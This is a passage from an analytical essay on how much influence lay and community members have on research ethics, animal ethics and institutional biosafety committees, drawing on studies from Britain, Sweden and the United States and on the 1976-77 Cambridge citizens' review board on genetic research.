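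Until 2011, Britain had a small group of independent committees for Phase I trials, in which healthy volunteers take a new drug, often before anyone else has. *Medical Dominance within Research Ethics Committees* (Humphreys, Thomas and Martin, 2014) reports interviews with ten expert and ten lay members, drawn from every such committee except the one on which Humphreys sat. *The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees* (Humphreys, 2012) gives a fuller account of the same interviews. Lay members typically held about a third of the seats, which was a larger share than on most American boards but still a minority, so the study cannot show what would happen if they held half.

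The argument rests on the sociologist Eliot Freidson's theory of professional dominance, in which a profession that controls what counts as expertise can unintentionally push aside other people's concerns. Humphreys reports that experts had founded the committees and tended to run them. All 20 interviewees had joined through a personal contact, and no lay interviewee had come in through another lay member. One expert mentioned having "two of my protégés on the committee".

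Humphreys reports that for 18 of the 20 interviewees, the main concern in committee discussions was safety, which meant starting doses, results from animal tests and rules for stopping a trial. Doctors and pharmacologists know most about these subjects, so their agreement more or less settled the matter. Lay members could gain standing by learning to talk about the science. Toxicologists, who were legally lay, often passed for experts because they already knew how to do this.

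Humphreys considers much of this discussion unnecessary. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs in Britain, was already checking the science and safety of each trial, and under official guidance ethics committees did not need to reconsider the quality of the science. The interviewees were unsure what the agency did and preferred to check for themselves. Humphreys objects that this left less attention for whether volunteers could understand the forms, whether the insurance was adequate and whether the rules on who could take part were fair. Doctors have no special authority on most of these questions.

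He is persuasive about how the committees recruited members and set priorities, but less so about whether experts overpowered lay members. Phase I volunteers take a risk with no prospect of medical benefit, so a sensible lay member might put safety first without any pressure from doctors. One lay interviewee had looked up drugs independently and questioned the doses because the reasoning behind them was unclear. A toxicologist said that safety was seldom a big problem and that the real difficulties were with the information for volunteers, where the committee could get "tied up in minutiae". If that is right, the longest arguments were about the subject lay members knew best, although experts claimed a big say in that too.

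The lay interviewees had also served longer than the experts, an average of 10.4 years compared with 8.4. People who felt useless would probably have left sooner. But the committees donated to members' chosen charities and later paid members directly, about £200 a meeting in one case. Many interviewees cited the charity payments as a reason for staying, and the committees dissolved after the payments ended.

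Several members could not tell which of their colleagues were lay, and some were unsure whether they were lay themselves. One was "99.9 per cent sure" of being the only lay member. This confusion is poor evidence of either medical dominance or equality, because it fits both. Humphreys takes it as a sign that only medical standing counted, but Jane in New Zealand was just as unsure who her lay colleagues were, and Gremillion and colleagues present her committee as one of equals.

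Humphreys had been a lay member of one of these committees since 2006, which gave him access few outsiders would have had. He counts the fact that the findings "ring-true" to his own experience in the study's favour, but this could equally mean that he found what he already believed. He analysed the transcripts alone. He also did not record any meetings, so he could not compare what interviewees told him with how long each of them spoke in them.

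The wider British record suggests that adding lay seats did little to clarify the lay role. Humphreys describes a survey by Julia Neuberger in the early 1990s, in which 34% of research ethics committees had fewer than two lay members and hospital doctors made up more than half of the total membership. The lay share has since risen to at least a third. Yet in 2004 Dyer found that lay members on local committees were still unclear about what they should be doing. Some took up correcting grammar, though a study of committees' letters to researchers found that the corrections did not always improve it.

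Members of ordinary committees still share some of the confusion that Humphreys described. Sidaway, Collett and Kolstoe (2023), in *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, consulted 151 members of English committees at training days in 2022. When asked for the most important questions in a review, groups of members mentioned risk and safety 19 times and participant information and consent nine times. Some wondered how much of the science was the MHRA's concern. One comment credited lay members with asking an obvious question whose answer everyone else had assumed. The notes from these sessions are weak evidence about lay influence because they did not separate lay from expert opinions, and staff of the agency that runs the committees took most of them.

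### What kind of expertise ethics review needs

Hapeshi (2014), in *Recruiting ethical expertise*, studied National Health Service committees in south-west England and reached a more favourable view of lay members' position. Using a technique called Q methodology, she asked members to arrange statements about the lay role on a grid by how much they agreed with each, then looked for groups of people who had arranged them in similar ways. She also interviewed ten members.

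Six views of the lay role emerged, including that lay members speak for ordinary people, that they are skilled individuals who represent nobody, that they do the same job as the experts, and that they complement the experts. The technique shows the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Overall, Hapeshi concludes that committee members see themselves as a team, contributing different things to a shared task.

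She therefore wants to replace the lay and expert categories with "specialists" and "generalists". Specialists would need to have, before joining, skills that the law requires on a committee, such as statistics and pharmacy. Generalists would bring everything else, including law, computing and the clinical experience of doctors and nurses. Every member would also receive training in ethics and regulation. A cardiologist and a solicitor would then belong to the same category, and neither could claim to be the expert on whether a study was ethical.

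Humphreys also wants doctors to have less authority over ethical questions, but his reason is that nobody can be an expert in what is right, and ordinary human competence is enough to judge it. Hapeshi thinks ethics review involves knowledge that members have to learn. If Humphreys is right, a committee could strengthen its lay members by giving them more seats or by leaving the science to the regulator. But if Hapeshi is right, the mix of skills matters more than the number of lay seats, and a committee that loses a lawyer should look for another lawyer.

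Lay members' own descriptions partly support Hapeshi. In a 2008 survey that Humphreys cites, 52% of lay members of NHS committees said their perspective came from their occupation, while only 20% mentioned being a potential research participant. But recruiting for skills would leave little room for someone like Laura Lee, whose contribution depended on not having the usual education, and training might even remove what made her useful.

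Hapeshi also starts from the premise that the committees protect patients adequately, and asks how such mixed groups work together. A researcher who starts there is more likely to hear about teamwork than about members who have given up speaking. Humphreys, who expected the categories to matter and found that medicine mattered more, has the opposite bias. The two studies also covered different kinds of committee, so each could be accurate for its own kind.

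### Animal ethics committees

Lay members have a harder task on committees that review animal experiments. These committees have to decide whether a study's likely benefits justify the harm to the animals, and there is no consent form for lay members to improve. Lay members also disagree with scientists more deeply, because some of them doubt that the research should happen at all.

For *The role of the animal ethics committee in achieving humane animal experimentation*, Schuppli observed committees and interviewed 28 members of four committees at universities in western Canada. She and a colleague, Fraser, later published an analysis of the interviews. Scientists and university staff were in the majority, and some community members found the atmosphere intimidating. Some community members also had ties to the university, so the seats reserved for them did not always go to outsiders. Schuppli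 and Fraser thought that these conditions could bias a committee towards scientific interests. But because the conditions occurred together, the interviews cannot show how much a larger lay share would help on its own.

Since 1989, Sweden's animal ethics committees have had equal numbers of lay and scientific members. *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* (Tjärnström, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes a committee of 14, with six researchers or animal technicians, six lay members, and a chair and deputy chair who are lawyers. People from outside science therefore hold eight of the 14 seats. Political parties choose four of the lay members, and animal welfare or animal rights organisations choose the other two.

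In 2013 Tjärnström and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the members of all the Swedish committees and received 74 usable replies, a response rate of about 46%. Members rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the climate for discussion was good, that others listened to them, that others took their contributions seriously and that they could influence the outcome. The median total, on a scale from 4 to 20, was 19 for researchers and 11 for lay members from animal organisations. The share who thought the committees considered all the relevant ethical aspects of a study was 82% among researchers and 25% among the animal organisations' members.

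The gap is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that lay members in general lack influence. Lay members from political parties were less negative than those from animal organisations. The party members also felt most for the patients who might benefit from a study, while the animal organisations' members felt most for the animals. Having equal numbers of lay people and scientists does little for a minority within the lay group. When the animal organisations' two members object to an experiment that everyone else supports, they lose by 12 to two.

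Members who are repeatedly overruled may also rate the discussion as worse than it was. Someone who opposes most animal research will be unhappy with a committee that approves it, even if the others listen politely. Dissatisfied members may have been more willing to reply as well. The survey received 18 replies from the parties' members and 17 from the animal organisations' members, although the parties have twice as many seats.

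Interviews with eight other people involved in the Swedish system suggest that the dissatisfaction was about more than losing. Several of them feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "too emotional" if they relied on anything but hard facts. Some described a harsh climate, and several said that members needed specialist knowledge or higher education to seem credible. Discussions tended to turn to technical improvements rather than whether the study was justified. This resembles what Humphreys found on drug committees, except that scientists did not have a majority on the Swedish committees.

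Recordings of meetings would help separate these explanations, but they are rare. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 empirical studies from the end of 2012 to mid-2024, seven of which relied on members' reports about themselves. One of the other five analysed 87 transcripts of discussions on ten American committees. Veterinarians and chairs made the most comments per person. Scientists made most of the comments overall, but fewer per person than other members.

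The American transcripts suggest that a group with many seats can fill most of a discussion even if each member says relatively little. More lay seats might therefore increase lay people's total speaking time without making any of them bolder. But whoever presented an application, usually a researcher, tended to determine which topics came up, and adding lay seats doesn't ensure that lay members will present applications.

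Milford and colleagues also found that members' accounts did not always match the records. In one survey, committee members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but transcripts and documents from other committees showed that those committees discussed alternatives only occasionally. Nobody compared the New Zealand members' reports of equality or the British members' reports of their main worries with recordings, so these could be inaccurate in the same way.

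Some specialists still want more lay seats. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (Ormandy, Weary and colleagues, 2019) reports on a forum of 11 experts from several countries who suggested adding community members to reduce the imbalance of power. One participant replied that diversity of views matters more, and that adding members will not necessarily produce it. The Swedish results support both points. Letting parties and animal organisations choose the lay members brought in different views, but the members whose views differed most from the scientists' felt they had little effect.

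### Whether lay numbers matter

No researcher in these studies assigned lay seats at random, and wherever lay members gained a large share, other things changed too. New Zealand also had a national scandal, lay chairs, term limits and a public expectation that lay members would restrain doctors. Gremillion and colleagues attribute the sense of equality there partly to numbers and partly to the status that the Cartwright Inquiry gave lay members, but eight interviews are not enough to separate the two. In Sweden, how lay members are chosen may matter as much as how many there are.

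The Swedish survey is nevertheless strong evidence that equal numbers alone do not make every lay member feel influential. New Zealand provides weaker evidence that lay members can feel like equals when they have half the seats and a lay chair. Neither country's experience shows what would happen if an American board went from one lay member to two. That change might matter more than going from five to six, because it would give an isolated member an ally.

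Researchers could get better evidence without an experiment. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) lists a Swedish study that used the minutes of committee meetings. If minutes survive from before and after 1989, researchers could compare how often the committees rejected studies or added conditions. They would have to allow for other differences between the two periods, including any change in who chaired the meetings.

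England could run an experiment because one agency appoints the members of more than 60 committees. When a seat became vacant on a committee that already met the legal minimums for lay and expert members, the agency could choose at random which kind of member to appoint. Detecting a change in one decision out of fifty would require more than the 7,700 applications calculated earlier for a simple comparison, because decisions by the same committee tend to be similar. The English committees would need several years to review that many applications, but they would be reviewing them even without the experiment.

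## Public members on biosafety committees in the United States

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) decide how American laboratories must contain genetically engineered organisms so that they don't infect staff or escape. Like the committees that review animal experiments, IBCs usually have no consent form for lay members to improve. Since 1976, scientists at institutions with NIH funding have generally needed a committee's approval before altering an organism's DNA.

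The Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), describes the membership rules. A committee needs at least five members, who must collectively have the expertise to judge the risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. These are the public's seats, but unlike the rule for IRBs, the rule does not reserve one for a nonscientist, so a geneticist from a nearby university can fill one.

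### How a committee reviews one experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an adeno-associated virus to carry a new gene into the cells of mice. The scientist in charge first assesses the risks and proposes one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 requires only basic precautions, while level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of new rules, says the assessment should cover the organism, how the genetic change might alter it, and what the staff will do with it. Using needles or creating airborne droplets, for example, makes an infection more likely.

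Safety staff then check the proposal before the committee discusses it. UCSF's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*, a page for researchers at the San Francisco medical university, lists a site review by safety staff and a preliminary review by the biosafety officer. The whole process can take one to two months. Staff will already have dealt with some problems by the time an unaffiliated member sees the application.

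In Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, described how he assigned applications to reviewers. Each application was 50 to 100 pages long. He gave it to members with relevant expertise or, if no member had it, looked for a reviewer at another institution. Under this system, an unaffiliated member with no laboratory training would rarely be a designated reviewer.

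At the meeting, members discuss whether the scientist's experience, the laboratory and the staff's training are good enough, and they agree on a biosafety level. Experts can disagree about the level. For example, the committee at New York Medical College debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses belonged at level 1 or level 2. A committee can approve the work, add conditions or refuse. It needs NIH's agreement to lower the containment level, according to NIH's summary of the current and proposed rules (2026).

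A lay member could usefully ask whether the local hospital would know how to treat an infected worker, or what happens if a mouse escapes. But the most important decision, the biosafety level, depends on how the virus behaves, so lay members have good reason to defer to the scientists on it.

### Early criticism

In *Institutional biosafety committees and public participation*, Dutton and Hochheimer (1982) studied 20 Californian committees as an experiment in involving the public. Briggle's encyclopedia entry, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, summarises their findings. The committees varied greatly in how well they worked, but they did little to support public participation. Some met too rarely or too informally to do their job, and the committees often lacked resources. Dutton and Hochheimer still thought it was a promising idea to have lay people and scientists regulate a technology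 together.

Two years later, by Briggle's account, Philip Bereano explained this by arguing that the scientists under regulation had largely written the rules and had defined the committees' task too narrowly. Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) then dominated many of the committees, and they tended to take a narrow view of risk and to dislike regulation. Bereano wanted the public to help judge the risks of science from political, social and environmental angles, but the committees gave them little chance to do that.

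The history of the rules supports Bereano's account of who wrote them. The rules grew out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where most of the participants were senior scientists. According to Undark, some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to take part. Senator Edward Kennedy later proposed a bill to have an independent commission regulate genetic engineering, but major scientific organisations campaigned against it and defeated it.

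If Bereano was right, public members could speak often, and even change decisions, without affecting what mattered most to them. A member who worried about who would profit from genetic engineering might persuade the committee to require better gloves. This member would look influential in a count of speaking time or decisive interventions. Adding public members might not help much, since discussions on Sweden's animal committees tended to turn to technical improvements even though lay people made up a large share of their members.

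A narrow task also has advantages. Hundreds of local committees would probably reach conflicting answers on whether genetic engineering was good for society, and a legislature is a better place to decide that. Lay members can learn a narrow subject more quickly. But these advantages justify a narrow task only if the public has a say in the broader questions elsewhere, and the scientists' campaign against Kennedy's bill made that less likely.

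Both studies date from the committees' first decade. Briggle notes that few researchers followed them up, and that many of the criticisms are hard to substantiate without neutral and comprehensive evaluations.

### What chairs reported in 1987

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, conducted the largest survey of the committees. In May 1987 it sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) reports that 261 (84%) replied. Of these, 205 chaired committees in what GAO called the public sector, meaning institutions that had to follow NIH's rules. The other 56 were in the private sector, where most companies followed the rules voluntarily.

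76% of the chairs said they would keep their unaffiliated members even if NIH stopped requiring them. The questionnaire called them "community members" and asked whether various statements about them were true.

| Statement about community members | Public-sector chairs who agreed | Private-sector chairs who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to review procedures | 67% | 81% |
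| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| They sometimes raise scientific issues that other members would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They have contributed very little to the review process | 44% | 32% |
| The committee spends too much time explaining technical issues to them | 23% | 35% |
| They threaten the security of proprietary information | 4% | 24% |

The answers are less consistent than the 76% suggests. In the public sector, 75% of chairs would definitely or probably keep their community members, yet 44% said these members had contributed very little, so at least 19% gave both answers. These chairs may have valued having an outsider present, or thought that removing the public would look bad. Either way, a chair's wish to keep a member is poor evidence that the member has any influence.

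Private-sector chairs were more positive on most points, even though they worried more about trade secrets. One reason may be that their committees gave outsiders more chances to participate. A quarter of public-sector committees had held no full meeting about recombinant DNA in the previous two years, compared with 9% in the private sector. Some of those institutions had no such research to discuss, but most probably did have some, since 90% of public-sector chairs reported it. The scientist whose work was under review attended all or most meetings at 71% of private-sector committees, compared with 20% in the public sector, so outsiders at companies could more often question the scientist directly. Only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a committee, and those that registered voluntarily may also have been unusually careful.

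Many committees did not always make decisions in meetings. Only 32% of public-sector chairs said the full committee met to decide every proposal that needed its approval, and 12% said it never did. The others used postal votes, telephone votes or the chair's own judgement for at least some proposals, and 7% of public-sector chairs decided every proposal alone. Public members of committees where the chair decided everything had no influence on approvals, however confident or well informed they were.

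Unaffiliated members also had to cope with technical paperwork. Just 26% of public-sector committees and 36% of private-sector ones required scientists to write applications that nontechnical members could understand, though this would have been an easy change. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for IBC Community Representatives* (2023) now advises asking community members how much detail they want.

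The committees seldom refused proposals. In the public sector, 93% of chairs said their committee rarely or never turned one down, and 81% said it approved more than half without changes. When a member, scientist or not, did change a decision, the change would therefore usually have been an added condition, but GAO did not ask who had suggested the conditions.

### Scientists in the public seats

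NIH originally wanted the unaffiliated members to be local citizens or nonscientists. But GAO found from the committees' membership records that the most common background among these members was genetic engineering. Committee chairs rated that background the least important for an unaffiliated member and public health the most important, but only about 25% of committees had an unaffiliated member from public health.

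A geneticist from another university will, unsurprisingly, sometimes notice a scientific problem that the local geneticists have missed. The 42% and 63% who reported such contributions may have been praising outside experts like this, so their answers do not show that people without scientific training can do the same.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 committees have a geneticist in a public seat. If 40 of those 60 chairs and only 2 of the other 40 say that unaffiliated members raise issues others miss, the total is 42%. The total would also be 42% if that share of chairs agreed in both groups. Lay members would almost never raise such issues in the first case, but would do so as often as geneticists in the second. GAO had the membership records and the chairs' answers, so it could have compared the two groups, but it published only the totals.

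The same doubt applies to the other answers, though not equally. Few chairs complained about having to explain technical issues, perhaps because many of their community members already understood them. The high figures for mentioning the community's concerns are better evidence of a lay contribution, because knowing the community does not require scientific training. However, a geneticist who lives nearby could also raise those concerns.

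Outside scientists provide some independence from the institution, and the chairs who said that unaffiliated members made reviews more impartial may well have been right. But a geneticist from another university still has a professional interest in light regulation of genetics, so appointing one does not address Bereano's complaint, which was about scientists in the field as a group.

Undark reported in 2022 that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Companies had asked David Gillum to serve as one, although he was the chief safety officer at Arizona State University and a past president of the biosafety profession's association. Adelman did not think any committee fulfilled NIH's aim of involving the local community.

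Recent rosters contain similar examples. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety* page lists its non-affiliated member under biochemistry, molecular biology and biotechnology. The University of Washington's April minutes (2025) name an employee of the county's public health department as a community member. That person has the background that chairs most wanted in 1987 and is well placed to represent the community's interest in health, but is not an ordinary citizen either. Two rosters are too few to show how common either kind of member is.

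Difficulty recruiting is probably part of the explanation. In 1987, 58% of public-sector chairs said that it was difficult to replace community members. Most people don't want to volunteer to read long technical applications, but biologists are more likely to be willing. In comments on the planned new rules, ABSA International (2026), which Gillum once led, complained that NIH's limits on how far away community members can live and its concerns about apparent conflicts of interest leave too few eligible and willing candidates.

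Companies that run biosafety committees for a fee fill the public seats differently. By 2022, three of them maintained more than 1,000 committees in total, many for clinics running gene therapy trials. One, Advarra, told Undark that it had a large network of community members in every major American city who could join a committee at short notice. It aimed to review proposals within six business days. A person in such a network may become good at reviewing applications and has no tie to the clinic, but that schedule leaves little time to find out what worries people who live near the clinic.

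Paying community members may also affect their independence. A rival company, Clinical Biosafety Services, paid its committee members about $150 a meeting. Hilda, in New Zealand, felt more independent because she was paid, but members of a commercial committee are paid by a business that could lose clients if it often refused to approve their work. An Advarra executive replied that pay does not depend on the decision, and that approving unsafe work would damage the company's reputation.

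### Missing minutes

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes. NIH required committees to give them to anyone who asked, and Hammond hoped the minutes would contain information about weapons research. Many universities refused, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

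Hammond was a campaigner, and a university that withholds minutes may still have a working committee, but other evidence also pointed to serious problems. According to Undark, researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that responded did not train their members, and many broke NIH's rules by approving some research without consulting the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. In 2007, NIH decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again.

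These failures limited public members' influence more than shyness could, because some committees held no meetings. NIH was unlikely to discover this itself because it did not audit the committees. An NIH official told Undark that auditing was not really the agency's role as a funder.

### Three meetings in New York

In October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and invitations, and after nearly five months a fifth said its minutes were ready.

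A reporter observed three committee meetings. At one, at New York University's medical centre, the committee discussed whether a laboratory had suitable precautions for work with a strain of the COVID-19 virus adapted to infect mice. The meeting took place online, but the university required the reporter to watch it from a conference room in midtown Manhattan, with a press officer, a biosafety administrator and someone from the legal office present. A spokesperson said the same rule would apply to any member of the public. This would discourage most people from attending, and public attendance was already rare. In 1987, 85% of the public-sector chairs who answered a question about attendance said no member of the public had come to a meeting in two years.

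The best documented intervention by a public member on one of these committees took place at Columbia University. A laboratory wanted to study the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and a community member questioned whether its procedures would keep the two apart. This was a serious concern because related viruses can sometimes exchange genetic material.

However, the Columbia case is weak evidence about lay members, because the member had expertise in clinical research. Someone without it might not have known that keeping the viruses apart was a problem. Undark also does not report whether the committee changed its conditions as a result. The case does show that a person from outside the university was willing to challenge a laboratory's safety procedures in front of its scientists. Three meetings are too few to show how often this happens, and the committees that let a reporter in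 were probably among the better ones.

### Public minutes since 2025

Researchers can now study these committees through published records. Institutions must post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025, with any redactions NIH allows, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page. NIH has also begun publishing the names of all members of active committees. The rosters include members' roles, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Anyone can now look up the unaffiliated members' occupations and count how many are scientists, which would update GAO's finding from almost 40 years ago.

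The minutes should also show which committees rarely meet. Stony Brook's page lists minutes for 12 meetings between June 2025 and May 2026, while the Allen Institute's *Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* page lists them for two, in September and December 2025. The difference may only reflect how much research each institution does.

A more ambitious study could compare decisions made with and without unaffiliated members present, since they sometimes miss meetings. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* recommends but does not require that at least one attend each meeting, whereas an IRB cannot meet without a nonscientist. The study would have to leave out institutions such as William & Mary, which do require an unaffiliated member at every meeting. For example, 400 committees that each met ten times a year and reviewed five proposals per meeting would review 20,000 proposals. If unaffiliated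 members were absent for a tenth of these, and their presence raised the share of proposals given extra conditions from 10% to 12%, one year of minutes would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less after allowing for similarity among the same committee's decisions.

Such a study would still not show how the members affected the decisions. Unless the minutes record who made each comment, researchers could not tell whether a good question came from a retired teacher or a virologist. Committees may also write down less if they know the public can read their minutes.

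### The rules proposed in 2026

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its guidelines with a policy that covers nearly all laboratory research on organisms and toxins that could harm people, whether or not it involves genetically modified organisms. The policy would keep the two unaffiliated members and state that they can vote. Minutes would follow a standard template and stay online for at least five years. Institutions would also have to post accident reports, so public members and their neighbours could see how well earlier precautions had worked.

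NIH took comments on the draft policy until 19 October, and *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (NIH, 2026) scheduled the final version for fall 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the existing guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027.

The most important change for public members is delegated review. The whole committee must now approve each proposal. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve several kinds of lower-risk work, including research on well-characterised cell lines and on some unmodified germs that cause treatable or less serious disease. The delegates would have to report each approval to the full committee, but they would not need to include a public member.

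This could help public members or weaken them. A committee with two hours for 12 proposals can spend ten minutes on each. If delegates handle eight, the other four get half an hour each, which gives a lay member more time to ask for an explanation. But scientists would usually decide which proposals were routine, and a public member who disagreed would find out only after the work had been approved. Many committees were already approving research without a full meeting in 1987, and the draft would make this legitimate for the safer experiments.

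The federal government is also taking more control of the most dangerous experiments. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological societies, describes a new government-wide policy that creates an independent federal review board. The policy prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, projects that may fall into this category remain paused until NIH sets out how it will apply the policy. Local public members would therefore have the most influence over experiments of intermediate risk, because delegates would approve many of the safer ones and federal officials would rule on the most dangerous.

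The draft might also encourage institutions to put more scientists in the public seats. The rules that the Office of Technology Assessment quoted in 1986 required members to have the necessary expertise "collectively", so some members could have none. The draft requires at least five members with "appropriate expertise, experience, and the capability to assess research involving biohazards". A cautious university with a committee of exactly five could conclude that the two unaffiliated members need such expertise too. ABSA International wants institutions to have more control over these appointments. That might bring in nonscientists whom the distance limit now excludes, but it would also give a university that prefers to appoint biologists more of them to choose from.

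## The citizens' board on genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents, whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should be allowed to do some of the riskier kinds of genetic engineering. Unlike the public members of biosafety committees, the board's members heard scientists as witnesses and then decided without them. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) includes comments by board member Sheldon Krimsky, who called the board a "singularly important counter-example" for anyone who doubted that citizens could grasp a complex technical debate.

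### How the city came to appoint a board

The dispute began with Harvard's plan for a "P3" laboratory. NIH's new guidelines set four containment levels, P1 to P4. A P4 laboratory was fully sealed, and staff showered after experiments. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes P3 as a cheaper alternative, with air locks, limited access and safety cabinets that relied on curtains of flowing air.

Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a newspaper cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had confronted the university throughout his career. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the city's parking problems.

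The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room are lay people who do not know their abbreviations. After the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause in P3 and P4 research, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that autumn. The council later extended the pause, which lasted seven months.

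The council left the choice of board members to the city manager, James Sullivan, who appointed residents "from different walks of life". In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs that people had wanted. He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The other design was a panel of biologists. Sullivan replied that the city had to decide only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He also mentioned the problems that could arise when scientists controlled experiments in which they had an interest.

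### Who sat on it

Accounts of the board's size differ. Sullivan's list had nine people, including the city's health commissioner as chair. Park and Thacher report that the commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women as voting members. This explains why newspapers at the time described a board of eight. Cambridge Day, in a fiftieth-anniversary article in June 2026, says seven, which is probably a mistake.

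Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took over as chair. The other voting members were a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a public health nurse who was also a social worker, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, and Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. Other accounts mention a saleswoman, a homemaker and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. These may be the same people, since Sullivan identified some members by their public or voluntary positions rather than their jobs. Writers also differ on Krimsky's profession, describing him as a sociologist, a philosopher of science or a professor of urban planning.

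None of the board's members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, but not all of them were strictly lay members. One was a specialist in infectious diseases, which is relevant training for judging whether bacteria could escape and make people ill. Sullivan also may not have kept out every partisan, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned against the laboratory.

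### The hearings

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Its task included reviewing NIH's guidelines, the methods for checking that laboratories followed them, and plans for accidents such as fires. It could request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' biohazards committees, and hire scientific consultants if Sullivan agreed.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Park and Thacher write that it met "biweekly" for over four months, while Cambridge Day reports that it met twice a week. Twice a week is more plausible, because the 100 hours would then average about three hours a meeting, compared with around 11 hours if the board had met once a fortnight.

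Some sessions were public and others were closed. The witnesses included NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Board members questioned them directly, which *A Controversy On Tape* likens to cross-examination. Much of the board's technical help came from these opposing witnesses, who could point out weaknesses in each other's evidence. All board members helped decide which issues remained unresolved, so no single expert adviser set the agenda.

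According to Krimsky, board members noticed that many assurances of safety in the testimony rested on analogies, evolutionary theory and extrapolation from a small amount of data. He said some also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. These are criticisms of the experts' reasons, so the members were not simply deferring. But Krimsky was praising a board he had belonged to, and he knew more about science policy than most residents did.

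Members may also have responded to how witnesses presented their case. Cambridge Day reports that the research's supporters had a more polished argument as well as better data. *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process* (Waddell, 1990) uses the board to argue that emotional appeals play a vital part in science policy. Scientists also respond to polish and emotion, so the board would not be unusual in this respect.

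### What the board recommended and the city enacted

The board presented its report to the council in January 1977, unanimously recommending that P3 research go ahead under NIH's guidelines with extra safeguards. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported the board's view that nobody properly knew either the risks or the benefits. Recommending the research despite that uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the standard Scheffler says the board adopted, that the research be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Presumably members thought the safeguards left only unreasonable doubts, but if they had applied the standard literally, they should have recommended against the research.

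On 7 February the council ratified all eight of the board's proposals, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these requirements to NIH's:

- Institutions had to write a manual of procedures and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- Their biohazards committees had to include several disciplines, technicians and at least one community representative with no tie to the institution, subject to approval by the city's Health Policy Board.
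- All P3 experiments had to use "EK2" organisms or safer ones. EK2 meant a weakened form of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to check that their host bacteria were a pure strain, and test whether the organisms they made resisted common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines.
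- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among these workers and report them to the health commissioner.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all such research in the city.
- Nobody could carry out experiments that NIH considered too hazardous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 organisms.

Laboratories also had to keep out rodents and insects. The city could fine violators $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

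Hayes said the board took its extra restrictions from other groups' reports on the research. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* traces one restriction, the EK2 rule, to a University of Michigan study that had recommended such a rule at all four containment levels. Michigan's regents limited it to levels P3 and P4 to save money. The Cambridge board's skill was therefore more in choosing among experts' proposals than in devising new ones.

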